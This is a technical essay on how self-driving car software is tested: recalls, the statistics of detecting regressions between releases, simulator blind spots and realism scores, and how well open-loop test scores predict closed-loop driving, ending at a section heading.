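Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs the traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports the number of vehicles as 4,488 and lists eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. The intersection recall followed a crash on 8 May, in which a Waymo car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, then moved forward and hit another vehicle.

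By then, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three of them entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. Another had tried to pass a police car running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris. He had never heard of one before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

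These recalls show gaps in what the software could do, but not regressions. The filings on floods and freeway construction zones cover systems dating back to March 2022 and don't identify a release that introduced the fault. Zoox's filing covers software released since 23 April 2026, but doesn't say that earlier software handled smoke any better. Press accounts of the two November filings don't settle whether either fault was a regression, so calling it one would require reading the filings themselves. The recall over stopped school buses is a better candidate for a regression because it concerns a particular release.

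The closed-lane incidents of October and November may have happened because the June fix was incomplete, because a later release undid it, or because Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles past closed lanes. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how many times cars passed such lanes safely under each release.

### Rare for a car, common for a fleet

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to companies developing driverless cars about a pattern of these cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) said that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and told the companies to prioritize fixing the problem. Eight days later, Zoox filed its recall and reported only one event of its kind.

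Both statements can be true, because a scene that one car seldom encounters can be common across a large fleet. Zoox also counted only heavy smoke at an active scene, while Morrison was writing about emergency scenes in general.

Like Morrison, Koopman is impatient with people using "edge case" as an excuse. He prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, so heavy winter coats are an edge case for a model trained only in summer. This definition helps engineers decide what to train on, but to estimate total risk they still need to know how often each case occurs on the road and how severe the outcome is.

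### What a small number of failures can show

A single failure can reveal a gap, as it did at Zoox, because people can see that what the car did was wrong. Showing that a release made such failures more frequent is harder, because it requires comparing counts from two releases, and small counts vary a lot by chance.

If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When a tester expects *m* failures, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is:

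P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

Suppose the old release fails once per million miles in some category and the new one fails twice. This is what a tester could see after a million miles on each:

| Failures seen | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% |

The new release has a 41% chance of producing at most one failure even though its failure rate has doubled, while the old release has a 26% chance of producing two or more at its usual rate.

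If *m* failures are expected, the probability of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. A million miles without a failure is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per million miles, at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the old model failed once per million miles, the new one could fail almost three times as often and still have a perfect record over its first million. To rule out a rate above 1 per million, the company needs about 3 million miles without a failure.

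### 18 million miles to notice a doubling

Suppose a company wants to know how far it must drive both releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. It looks only for increases and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Let *N* be the distance driven on each release, in millions of miles.

The company expects *N* failures from the old release and 2*N* from the new one, a difference of *N*. The variance of a Poisson count equals its expected value, so the difference has a variance of *N* + 2*N* = 3*N* and a standard deviation of √(3*N*).

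To keep false alarms to 5%, the company sets its threshold at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. To catch a real doubling 80% of the time, the expected difference must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold. So:

*N* = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(3*N*)

*N* = 2.487² × 3 ≈ 18.5

The company has to drive about 18 million miles on each release. Over that distance, it expects about 18 failures from the old release and 37 from the new one. The mileage estimate uses a normal approximation; other standard methods give between 18 and 20 million. If the company already knows the old release's failure rate very precisely, it needs only about 8 million miles on the new one.

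Waymo reported in an earlier safety update that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. Its whole fleet would cover 18 million miles in less than five weeks, but a trial group with 5% of the fleet would need about 90 weeks. Smaller changes and rarer failures take much longer:

| Failures per million miles, old and new | Miles needed on each release | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
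| 1 and 2 | 18.5 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 and 1.5 | 62 million | 15 weeks |
| 1 and 1.2 | 340 million | 85 weeks |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 185 million | 46 weeks |

Waymo's actual rate of injury crashes is close to 1 per million miles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts it at 0.67, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At Waymo's rate, detecting a doubling of all injury crashes would take about 28 million miles of driving on each release.

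But suppose one scenario category causes 1% of those crashes, and only crashes in that category double. A company that counted them separately would need about 2.8 billion miles on each release to distinguish the increase from chance. A company that counted only total crashes would see a 1% rise and need about 185 billion miles. Counting separately reduces the required miles by a factor of 67, but they are still too many to drive, at least when the test relies on crashes.

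Counting every encounter, not just the crashes, can help a great deal. In the running example, failures at the worker's stop sign rise from one in 200 encounters to one in 50, and about 690 encounters with each release would be enough to notice the increase. If a car meets such a sign every 5,000 miles, that takes about 3.4 million miles per release, provided every encounter is recorded. Accelerated testing can produce the encounters without the miles of driving between them.

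The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because real failures often come in clusters. Of the 13 freeway events that Waymo listed in June, 12 happened on just two days, as one car after another came to the same kind of closure. A cluster of seven gives less information about the long-run rate than seven failures in different places and weeks. If clusters of one, five and seven were typical, the company would need nearly six times as many miles, or about 107 million on each release. An advantage of clusters is that people notice them. Waymo's field-safety committee met the day after each of the two larger ones.

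### Watching hundreds of categories at once

If a company tracks 300 categories and runs this test on each, it should expect 15 false alarms even when the new release is no worse at anything. If 10 categories have doubled in frequency, the test will on average catch eight of them and flag 14 or 15 that haven't changed. Engineers would then have about 22 alarms to investigate, most of them false.

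The company could set a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 300 categories to about 5%. Each category could then have only a 0.017% chance of a false alarm. This raises the threshold from 1.645 to about 3.59 standard deviations, and the distance needed to catch a doubling from about 18 million to 59 million miles on each release.

It could also keep the looser threshold and recheck every flagged category with new data. If it drives the same distance again, on average fewer than one of the 15 false alarms will be flagged a second time. But a real doubling also has to be flagged both times, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

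The new data matter because of regression to the mean. Categories that looked bad partly by chance will usually look better next time, even if nobody changes the software. Engineers who retrain the model after a bad month and then see fewer failures may credit the retraining for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

Adding the categories together avoids the false alarms. If the failure rate doubled in all 300 categories, the total would rise from 300 to 600 failures per million miles, and the company could notice within about 62,000 miles. But if some categories get worse while others improve, the changes can again cancel out in the total.

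### From test miles to fleet miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

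By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which reaches the lower end of Kalra and Paddock's range, and it was adding about 50 million each quarter. It now has enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. A gap as large as the one between 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles would show up within about 2 million miles, if the human figure is right and describes comparable driving.

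Comparing one release with the next is much harder. The difference between them is usually smaller, and the 271.3 million miles come from many releases, so a new one starts with no miles of its own. Deaths are the hardest to compare. If a release doubled the rate from one death per 100 million miles to two, the company would need about 1.85 billion miles on each release to detect the change. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving that far on the new release alone would take more than nine years, and the company would have replaced it long before then.

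## Why a simulator built from the same driving data can miss the loss

Most releases never drive enough miles on the road for a company to compare them properly, so companies do much of the comparison in simulation. In February 2026, when its driverless cars had covered nearly 200 million miles, Waymo said that its software was also driving billions of miles in virtual worlds. Simulated miles are cheap, and testers can put two releases through the same scenes. But many simulators get their streets and traffic from driving logs, often from the same fleet that supplied the driving model's training data. If those logs contain few hand-held stop signs, the model may handle the signs badly and the simulator may not show it.

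### The road worker's sign in a simulator

To build a test from driving data, engineers choose logged scenes, rebuild them and add simulated traffic agents. The new release then drives through each scene, and a program scores the results and averages them. Any of these steps can hide the regression at the worker's sign.

The chosen scenes may not include a hand-held stop sign. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition to build realistic simulated traffic. Its data come from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, which is about 574 hours of driving, or roughly 11,500 miles at an average of 20 mph. If a car meets a hand-held stop sign every 5,000 miles, a random sample of that size would include about two.

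Scene libraries for testing can be much smaller. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior* (2026) offers about 900 reconstructed scenes for AlpaSim, the company's open-source simulator, and describes testing across "millions of virtual miles". If the 900 were a random sample of everyday driving, in which unusual situations make up about 0.03%, there would be a 76% chance that the library contained none. Driving through the same scenes a thousand times wouldn't add any.

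Even if the sign is in the scenes, the software still has to rebuild it correctly. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes turning logs into "Gaussian splats", huge numbers of soft-edged coloured blobs that together reproduce the recorded images. According to Waymo, images from this method break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured the new view.

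That makes a missed stop hard to test. The logged car waited at the sign, so its cameras recorded the road beyond the sign only after the worker had turned it round and the lorry had gone. In simulation, a release that fails to stop enters the part of the scene with the least data. If the rebuilt sign always faces the car, it is also easier to read than the real one, which kept turning away.

Many simulators don't produce images. In the Waymo challenge, each road user is a box with a position and a heading, and the perception software is assumed to have worked correctly. The road worker becomes a pedestrian-sized box with no sign. If the new release fails because it misreads the sign, this kind of simulator can't reproduce the failure. The current rules, in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, also leave out any road user that enters the scene after the simulation starts, such as a lorry that appears from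 behind a fence four seconds later.

The traffic agents then determine what happens if the car doesn't stop. Montali and colleagues point out that agents replaying a log are far too aggressive, because they never give way, while agents following simple rules are too accommodating. If the simulated lorry gives way too readily, driving past the sign may have no consequences. Yet popular simulators typically use one of these two kinds of agent, according to the survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

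Agents that learn from logs behave more naturally, but they need examples. Nearly every log of such a sign shows the lorry driver backing out in front of cars that have stopped, so the logs contain little evidence of what the driver does when a car keeps coming. They also contain few serious human mistakes. Rahmani and colleagues stress that crash risk depends on rare late reactions, so an agent with a realistic average reaction time can still be far too safe.

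Learned agents can also be too dangerous. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes for an obstacle the recording vehicle can't see. The log shows a stop with no visible cause, and an agent trained on it may learn to stop on a clear road. In the paper's tests, a pretrained agent model called CAT-K produced collisions in 15.7% of simulated scenes, compared with 5.2% in the logs. Most of the logged collisions are probably measurement errors, because real collisions are much rarer than that.

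As a release drives in simulation, its route departs from the recorded one, which researchers call simulation drift. If the fleet was running the old release when it recorded the log, the old release will tend to stay close to the log in simulation. A mistake that only the new release makes takes the car away from the log, so the simulator is likely to be least accurate where the two releases differ.

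Finally, a failure that the simulator reproduces perfectly still needs a metric that counts it, and nuPlan has none for obeying signals.

### Wrong weights and wrong outcomes

A simulator can have the wrong share of each category, which is a coverage error, or the wrong failure rate within a category, which is an outcome error. Let *w* and *r* be a category's weight and failure rate on the road, as before, and *v* and *s* its weight and failure rate in the simulator. Then:

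simulated total − road total = sum of (*v* − *w*) × *r* + sum of *v* × (*s* − *r*)

The first sum is the coverage error and the second is the outcome error. In the running example, the new release raises rare failures from 100 to 250 per million miles. Suppose a simulator gets ordinary driving right but shows no change in the rare category, leaving its failure rate at 100:

| | Simulator shows 250 rare failures | Simulator shows 100 rare failures |
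|---|---|---|
| Test weights (0.5% rare) | 10.45 → 9.21, 12% better | 10.45 → 8.46, 19% better |
| Road weights (2% rare) | 11.80 → 12.84, 9% worse | 11.80 → 9.84, 17% better |

Only the simulator with both the right weights and the right outcomes shows that the new release does worse on the road. Correcting the weights alone reduces the apparent improvement only from 19% to 17%. It also increases the outcome error from 0.75 to 3 failures per million miles, because the wrong failure rate now has four times the weight. With road weights, the simulator would have to reproduce at least 98 of the 150 extra failures, about two-thirds, before it stopped showing an overall improvement.

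An error that affects both releases often doesn't cancel out. If the simulated lorry driver is so careful that half of all rare failures disappear under either release, the rare rates become 50 and 125, and even with road weights the total falls from 10.80 to 10.34. The simulator correctly shows that rare failures have multiplied by 2.5, but it still shows a 4% improvement overall.

### When the model and the simulator share their data

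A simulator with many faults could still be useful if its faults were unrelated to the driving model's. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, the model mishandles 100 of them, and the simulator makes 100 look harmless. If the two sets are unrelated, they overlap in about 10 hazards, and testing can reveal the other 90 that the model mishandles. But if both sets come from gaps in the same logs, the overlap might be 80, and testing would reveal only 20.

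Labels can cause the same problem. If the software that labels the logs marks the road worker as an ordinary pedestrian, the model doesn't learn about the sign and the simulator doesn't display it. A good score then mainly shows that the model's behavior fits a simulator with the same omission.

NVIDIA now provides a set of tools that includes 1,727 hours of driving data from 25 countries, a driving model called Alpamayo 1, and scenes rebuilt from NVIDIA's own recordings for the model to drive through. This makes research much easier, but anyone who trains on one part and tests on another needs to check whether the two parts lack the same situations.

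Running more simulations doesn't remove an error that the simulator and the driving model share. NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim runs to an evaluation reduced the variance of key real-world metrics by up to 83%. A reduction of 83% is roughly what a company would get from six times as many independent road results. Lower variance makes an estimate steadier, but it doesn't show that simulated failures match real ones in a category the company has hardly ever recorded.

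### Tuning to the same scenes

The gap between simulator and road can widen when developers reuse the same scenes. Suppose they test 20 equally good builds on 900 fixed scenes, and each build has a 90% chance of passing any given scene. The best score will be about 92% by chance. The developers keep that build, although it would pass about 90% of new scenes, like the rest. If they then fix its failures and repeat the process, the score keeps rising, but performance outside the 900 scenes improves only if the fixes carry over.

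The problem is more direct when a model trains inside the simulator. NVIDIA's AlpaGym tool trains driving models by reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, with rewards based on AlpaSim's own metrics. If the final test uses the same scenes and metrics, the model has already trained on them and may have learned to rely on the simulator's quirks, such as simulated drivers who always give way.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained some simulated drivers in recorded traffic that never reacts. Others learned mainly by self-play, in which all the road users are copies of the driver being trained. When tested in recorded traffic, the drivers trained in it caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes, compared with 0.6–0.7% for the best self-play drivers. When every car could react, the rate for drivers trained in recorded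 traffic rose to 0.8–1.2%, while the self-play drivers collided in about 0.2% of scenes. Each group did better in the kind of traffic it had trained in, so which group looked safer depended on the test traffic.

The Waymo challenge limits such tuning by keeping the test recordings hidden and allowing only three test submissions every 30 days. Developers inside a company may run the same scenario set many times a day.

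### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

Developers commonly use the Waymo challenge to measure how realistic simulated traffic is. Each entry gets one second of a logged scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring program then calculates how likely the logged future was, given those 32 versions.

Suppose a logged car was doing 30 mph at some moment. If it is in the same speed band in 16 of the 32 simulated futures, the logged speed has a likelihood of about 0.5. If it is in that band in none of them, the likelihood is close to zero. The program does this for nine features:

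- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a collision occurs.
- **Map:** distance to the road edge and whether the road user leaves the road.

Each scene's score is a weighted average of the nine likelihoods, and the final score is the mean over all scenes. In the original version, collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature, so each had 2/11 of the total weight. Waymo added a tenth feature, running a red light, in 2025.

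In the 2023 competition, the winning entry scored 0.517, while an entry that copied the logged future scored 0.765. The gap was especially large for collisions, where the scores were 0.451 and 0.999. The score therefore does detect clearly unrealistic traffic.

The test's average score is much less sensitive to rare events. The test set has 44,920 scenes. If unusual situations made up 0.03% of them, there would be about 13, and an entry whose score dropped from 0.75 to zero in all 13 would lose about 0.0002 from its average. In April 2025, the two best entries listed in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) differed by 0.002, about ten times that loss.

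Each scene also has only one logged future. If human drivers make some mistake once in 1,000 similar moments, an agent that never makes it will score at least as well in the other 999. A safety test should include that rare mistake, but including it adds almost nothing to an entry's score.

Agent models can also fail when something else controls the tested car. In the challenge, entrants simulate that car as well as the traffic around it. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) instead made the car follow its recorded path while the agent models controlled the other road users. Models with top scores on the normal test then failed in a significant number of scenes. In a release test, the driving model controls the car, so the agent model has to make the traffic react sensibly to a car it doesn't control.

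### Realistic scores and collisions

Cornelisse and colleagues compared realism with safety by placing each kind of simulated driver in 10,000 scenes of recorded traffic. One was SMART, an agent model that learned by imitating human driving. The self-play drivers learned from simulated experience, either with a small amount of human data or with none:

| Simulated driver | Human driving data | Realism score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
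|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |

The driver with the highest realism score caused more than twice as many collisions as the driver with the second-highest score, but the least realistic driver caused the most. A higher realism score therefore didn't consistently mean either more or fewer collisions.

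SMART's collision rate wasn't realistic, either. The scenes last nine seconds, so causing a collision in 1.6% of them means about one every nine minutes. Recorded traffic can't brake to avoid a crash, which inflates the figure, but human drivers still cause collisions far less often. An average over all the scenes also hides how results depend on difficulty. The at-fault rate for self-play with human data was 0.7% over all the scenes, but between 2.1% and 2.8% on the 200 hardest interactive ones.

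The score can even reward an agent for copying an error in the log. In one scene that Wang and colleagues examined, sensor noise made it look as if the human driver had hit the edge of the road. An agent model that left the road in 6.7% of its simulated futures scored 0.700, while a version trained to drive more safely left the road in 0.5% and scored 0.550. They estimate that such cases make up about 6% of scenes. In the wider test, though, the same safety training reduced the collision rate from 12.4% to 9.3% and slightly raised the realism score. Their tests used the 2024 scoring rules, which the organisers had signalled they would revise.

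The unexplained stops in driving logs cause a similar problem. In an example from the 2026 study of hidden obstacles, an agent that copied the log and stopped on an empty road scored 0.612, while an agent that used a correction method called CRAFT drove on and scored 0.510. Across the study's test scenes, CRAFT reduced CAT-K's collision rate from 4.7% to 3.9% but also lowered its realism score from 0.765 to 0.719.

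Defenders of the score can reply that it is meant to measure likeness to human driving, and that simulated people should make mistakes. Montali and colleagues make a similar argument about several 2023 entries that tried to minimise collisions. Because distracted drivers exist, they say, this could remove rare but realistic behaviour from the simulation. One method discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. If the tested car had caused some of those collisions, discarding them would make it look safer than it was.

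CRAFT carries a similar risk. Its training treats wrong-way driving and running red lights as faults to suppress, but a real car has to cope with people who do these things. The best agents for testing a release would make human mistakes about as often as humans do, but there are too few recorded mistakes to check whether an agent meets that standard.

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends this criticism to driving simulators in general. It argues that simulators reproduce everyday traffic well but contain too few of the conditions that lead to serious crashes. One reason is that developers usually vary those conditions independently. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking each occur 1% of the time, but only in heavy rain, which falls 5% of the time. During the rain, each has a 20% chance. If they are independent of one another during the rain,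 all three occur together once in 2,500 moments. A simulator that draws each one independently at its 1% rate would combine them only once in a million.

Li and colleagues add that developers usually report the total distance simulated, which doesn't show whether they tested the dangerous combinations. Their paper doesn't measure how often this problem leads a company to approve a bad release, but the arithmetic shows that a simulator could match every individual statistic and still make a deadly combination 400 times too rare.

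### Generated floods, tornadoes and elephants

Developers can respond by creating situations that the logs lack. Waymo says most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own road data. Its World Model instead starts from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road users or convert an ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

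NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes using generative models to vary weather and lighting and add edge cases. Simulators that rebuild recordings struggle with new or highly dynamic scenes, so *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a model that generates what the cameras see as the car drives. NVIDIA has shown Alpamayo 1 driving through such a generated world.

Tesla's Elluswamy described a similar approach in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, a research workshop talk in October 2025. According to a summary posted by Sawyer Merritt, Tesla considers evaluation its hardest challenge because a model can do well offline and fail on the road. Its test sets give extra weight to edge cases instead of easy highway driving. A neural network generates the views from eight cameras, and testers can add a pedestrian or make another car cut in. They also replay past failures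 to check whether a new model handles them better.

These methods can largely solve the coverage problem for known categories. A simulator can generate the hundreds of encounters needed to notice the regression at the worker's sign, and testers can report the category separately or give it the right weight in the total. Training the simulator on outside video also makes it less likely to have the same gaps as the driving model, unless the driving model was initially trained on the same videos.

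But someone has to think of a category before asking for it. Random variation can produce combinations that nobody listed, but testers then have to recognise which results are failures and estimate how often such scenes occur on real roads. They need the same estimate for a scene generated from a written prompt, such as a tornado, because the prompt doesn't supply one.

A generated scene that looks realistic can also behave unrealistically. If the world model has learned mostly from drives in which cars stopped in time, its simulated lorry may stop implausibly when a release drives past the worker's sign. Generated lidar is even harder to check. Waymo trained the World Model to generate lidar data using what it had learned from video, but there may be no real lidar recording of an encounter with an elephant to compare it with. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well results in generated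 scenes predict results on the road.

In February 2026, about two months before the incident behind its flood recall, Waymo showed generated scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo hasn't said whether it had tested the software in generated floods or, if it had, what happened, so the simulator may not have been at fault.

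## What experiments show about test scores and driving quality

Open-loop tests are the cheapest way to compare driving models, and closed-loop simulation is cheaper than driving on real roads. Several research teams have put the same models through a cheaper test and a harder one to see whether the scores agree. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If one of the scores measures error, so that lower is better, perfect agreement is −1.

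Suppose a company has two models and keeps the one with the better test score. If test scores and driving quality both roughly follow a bell curve, and the size of the correlation between them is *r*, the chance that the company has kept the better driver is:

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

That is 50% when *r* is 0, 63% when it is 0.4, 75% when it is 0.7 and 86% when it is 0.9.

### Same error, different driving

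Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the network size, the training method and the amount of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. Each model predicted the steering in recorded drives, then attempted 25 trips by itself in a town and weather it had not trained on.

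Among the better-scoring half of the models, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A large steering error that lasts a second hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

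The correlation rose to 0.77 when the models were also tested on images from cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble the view from a car that has started to go off course, so they show whether the models would steer back. With the front camera alone, scoring only whether the models steered left, right or straight on raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.65.

The choice of test town mattered too. A model trained without any technique to discourage memorising completed 23 of 25 trips in its training town but 2 in the new town. Another, trained with heavy random changes to its images and network, completed 22 in the training town and 9 in the new one. A tester who used only the training town would have slightly preferred the first model, even though it did much worse in the new town.

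The team checked the models' predictions against 1,816 real dashcam videos but didn't let any model drive a real car. The best model matched the human's choice in 83.3% of cases and the worst in 78.0%. The two were nearly equal on straight driving, at 90.4% and 90.0%, but in turns the best model matched 50.7% of the time and the worst 32.4%.

### Weaker agreement in harder traffic

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the exercise with more complex traffic. They made 82 variants of one driving model by changing its image-processing network, its training time and whether it used lidar, and by switching off random parts of the network during tests. The variants drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score worked like the one in Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark that TrajWAM used.

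The left-right-straight measure now had a correlation of 0.22 with driving quality. The correlation for another measure from 2018, which ignores errors that are small relative to the recorded steering, fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The two studies used different models, routes and definitions of good driving, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop.

Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors where the model was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran a model several times on the same scene, each time with different random parts switched off, and checked how much its answers varied. This raised the correlation to 0.69, from about 0.61 for the best earlier measure, a gain of 13%. A company choosing between two models would then have about a 74% chance of picking the better driver, up from 71%. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the team optimised the weights in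 its formula. The method also gives no extra weight to confident mistakes, so it could fail to flag a release that confidently misreads the road worker's sign.

The team also tested the method on small robots and a remote-controlled car. Indoors, where the robots faced traffic lights and mechanical toys that crossed their path, the uncertainty-weighted error agreed better with every driving result than the other measures did. On longer outdoor routes across a pedestrian plaza, it best predicted which models would finish, but plain error better predicted the driving score. The team left tests on full-sized cars for future work.

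### A correlation of 0.90 from eight models

Newer open-loop tests measure more than the distance from a human's path. NAVSIM checks whether a four-second plan would avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area, keep enough distance from other road users, make progress and be comfortable. The other traffic still moves as it did in a recording of a real drive.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for 15 driving models. Eight had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and the rank correlation between the two, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.90. For seven models with results for plain distance from the recorded path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36, although the scores it lists give −0.14. The model with the smaller distance drove better in 11 of 21 pairs, about what would be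 expected by chance.

So NAVSIM's checks seem to be a real improvement, but eight models leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual way to estimate it is to convert the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

½ × ln((1 + 0.90) / (1 − 0.90)) ≈ 1.47

The 95% margin on that scale is 1.96 / √(8 − 3), or about 0.88, which gives limits of 0.59 and 2.35. Converting these back gives a correlation between about 0.5 and 0.98. At the lower end, the model with the better NAVSIM score would be the better driver in only about two out of three pairs.

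The overall figure also owes a lot to three older or weaker models that did badly on both tests. Agreement is worse among the top five:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |

DriveSuprim beat SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM but drove worse on Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive beat both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM but drove worse than either on Bench2Drive. These are the only three reversals among the 28 possible pairs, and all are within this group of five models, which has a rank correlation of 0.60. A company choosing between releases is usually comparing models with similar scores, so this lower correlation may be more relevant to it, though five models is a very small sample.

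Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise as too slow. I don't think their data support that explanation for these two reversals, because SafeDrive scored higher than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on progress as well as on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues also say that the Bench2Drive scoring rules they used for these eight models count slow driving separately. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because a single model's driving score can vary by about 5 points from run to run.

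The eight models differ in their cameras, networks and training data, which could weaken the agreement. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular pattern as one type of model received more data and computing power. Training an existing model for longer resembles this case, but a company's releases can also differ in what the training rewards.

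### A new version with a better score and worse driving

DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to an earlier driving model, DiffusionDrive, with rewards based on open-loop scores. It did better than the original on NAVSIM. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both versions through 421 eight-second closed-loop scenarios. The original scored 43.29 out of 100 and the new version 29.81, while the recorded human driving scored 91.14. The new version also did worse than the original when the surrounding cars reacted to it, and when some of them deliberately created danger.

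Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing two releases. The overall closed-loop score dropped, not just the score in a rare category, and the open-loop test did not show the drop. But BridgeSim draws its own camera images, which look different from the real ones that both versions trained on, so the new version may have scored lower only because it handles unfamiliar images less well.

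Zhao and colleagues tried to separate that problem from the others. They found that correcting how the models interpreted the images could recover much of the lost image understanding. A larger problem was how the models chose between possible plans. The models had learned to rate a whole four-second path, but in closed loop the car follows only the first half-second before the model plans again. Agreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply as the simulations ran beyond four seconds.

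The researchers then added a program that rated the plans differently and kept the previous plan unless a new one was better. This program and the image correction together raised the new version's score from 29.81 to 61.46 and the original's from 43.29 to 67.84. Both versions had apparently been producing better plans than the ones they chose. The gain is inflated, though, because the program rated plans with much the same metrics as the final test and had access to an accurate map.

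### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In closed loop, a model that drifts towards the kerb then sees a view that may be rare in its training data. This would explain why angled cameras made the 2018 test much more informative.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a model turns the car half a degree per second too far to the left at 10 metres per second (22 mph). If it doesn't correct itself, the car is 0.7 metres off course after four seconds, probably still in its lane. After eight seconds it is 2.8 metres off and in the next lane. An open-loop test with four-second plans doesn't measure this later drift, because each new plan starts from the human's recorded path. A model whose steering errors were the same size but alternated between left and right could stay in its lane.

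Comparing a plan with a single recorded path can penalise a safe alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. It can also reward a plan that nearly matches the path but clips the obstacle. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each plan with several reference paths for the same scene. A plan scores up to 10 if it resembles the expert's path, 7 if the speed is wrong, 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the navigation instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it crashes.

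On Bench2Drive scenes driven by a single model, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with the closed-loop driving score, compared with −0.45 for distance from the expert's path. Because all the drives came from one model, these figures show how well each measure separates that model's good drives from its bad ones, but not whether it can rank different models.

Finally, a metric stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them score close to the maximum. All eight models in the NAVSIM comparison scored at least 99.9 for comfort. Their collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 and had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the driving score. But small differences near the maximum can still be important. Hydra-NeXt lost 1.9 points for collisions, almost four times as many as the 0.5 SafeDrive lost.

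### From 92 to 42 on altered scenes

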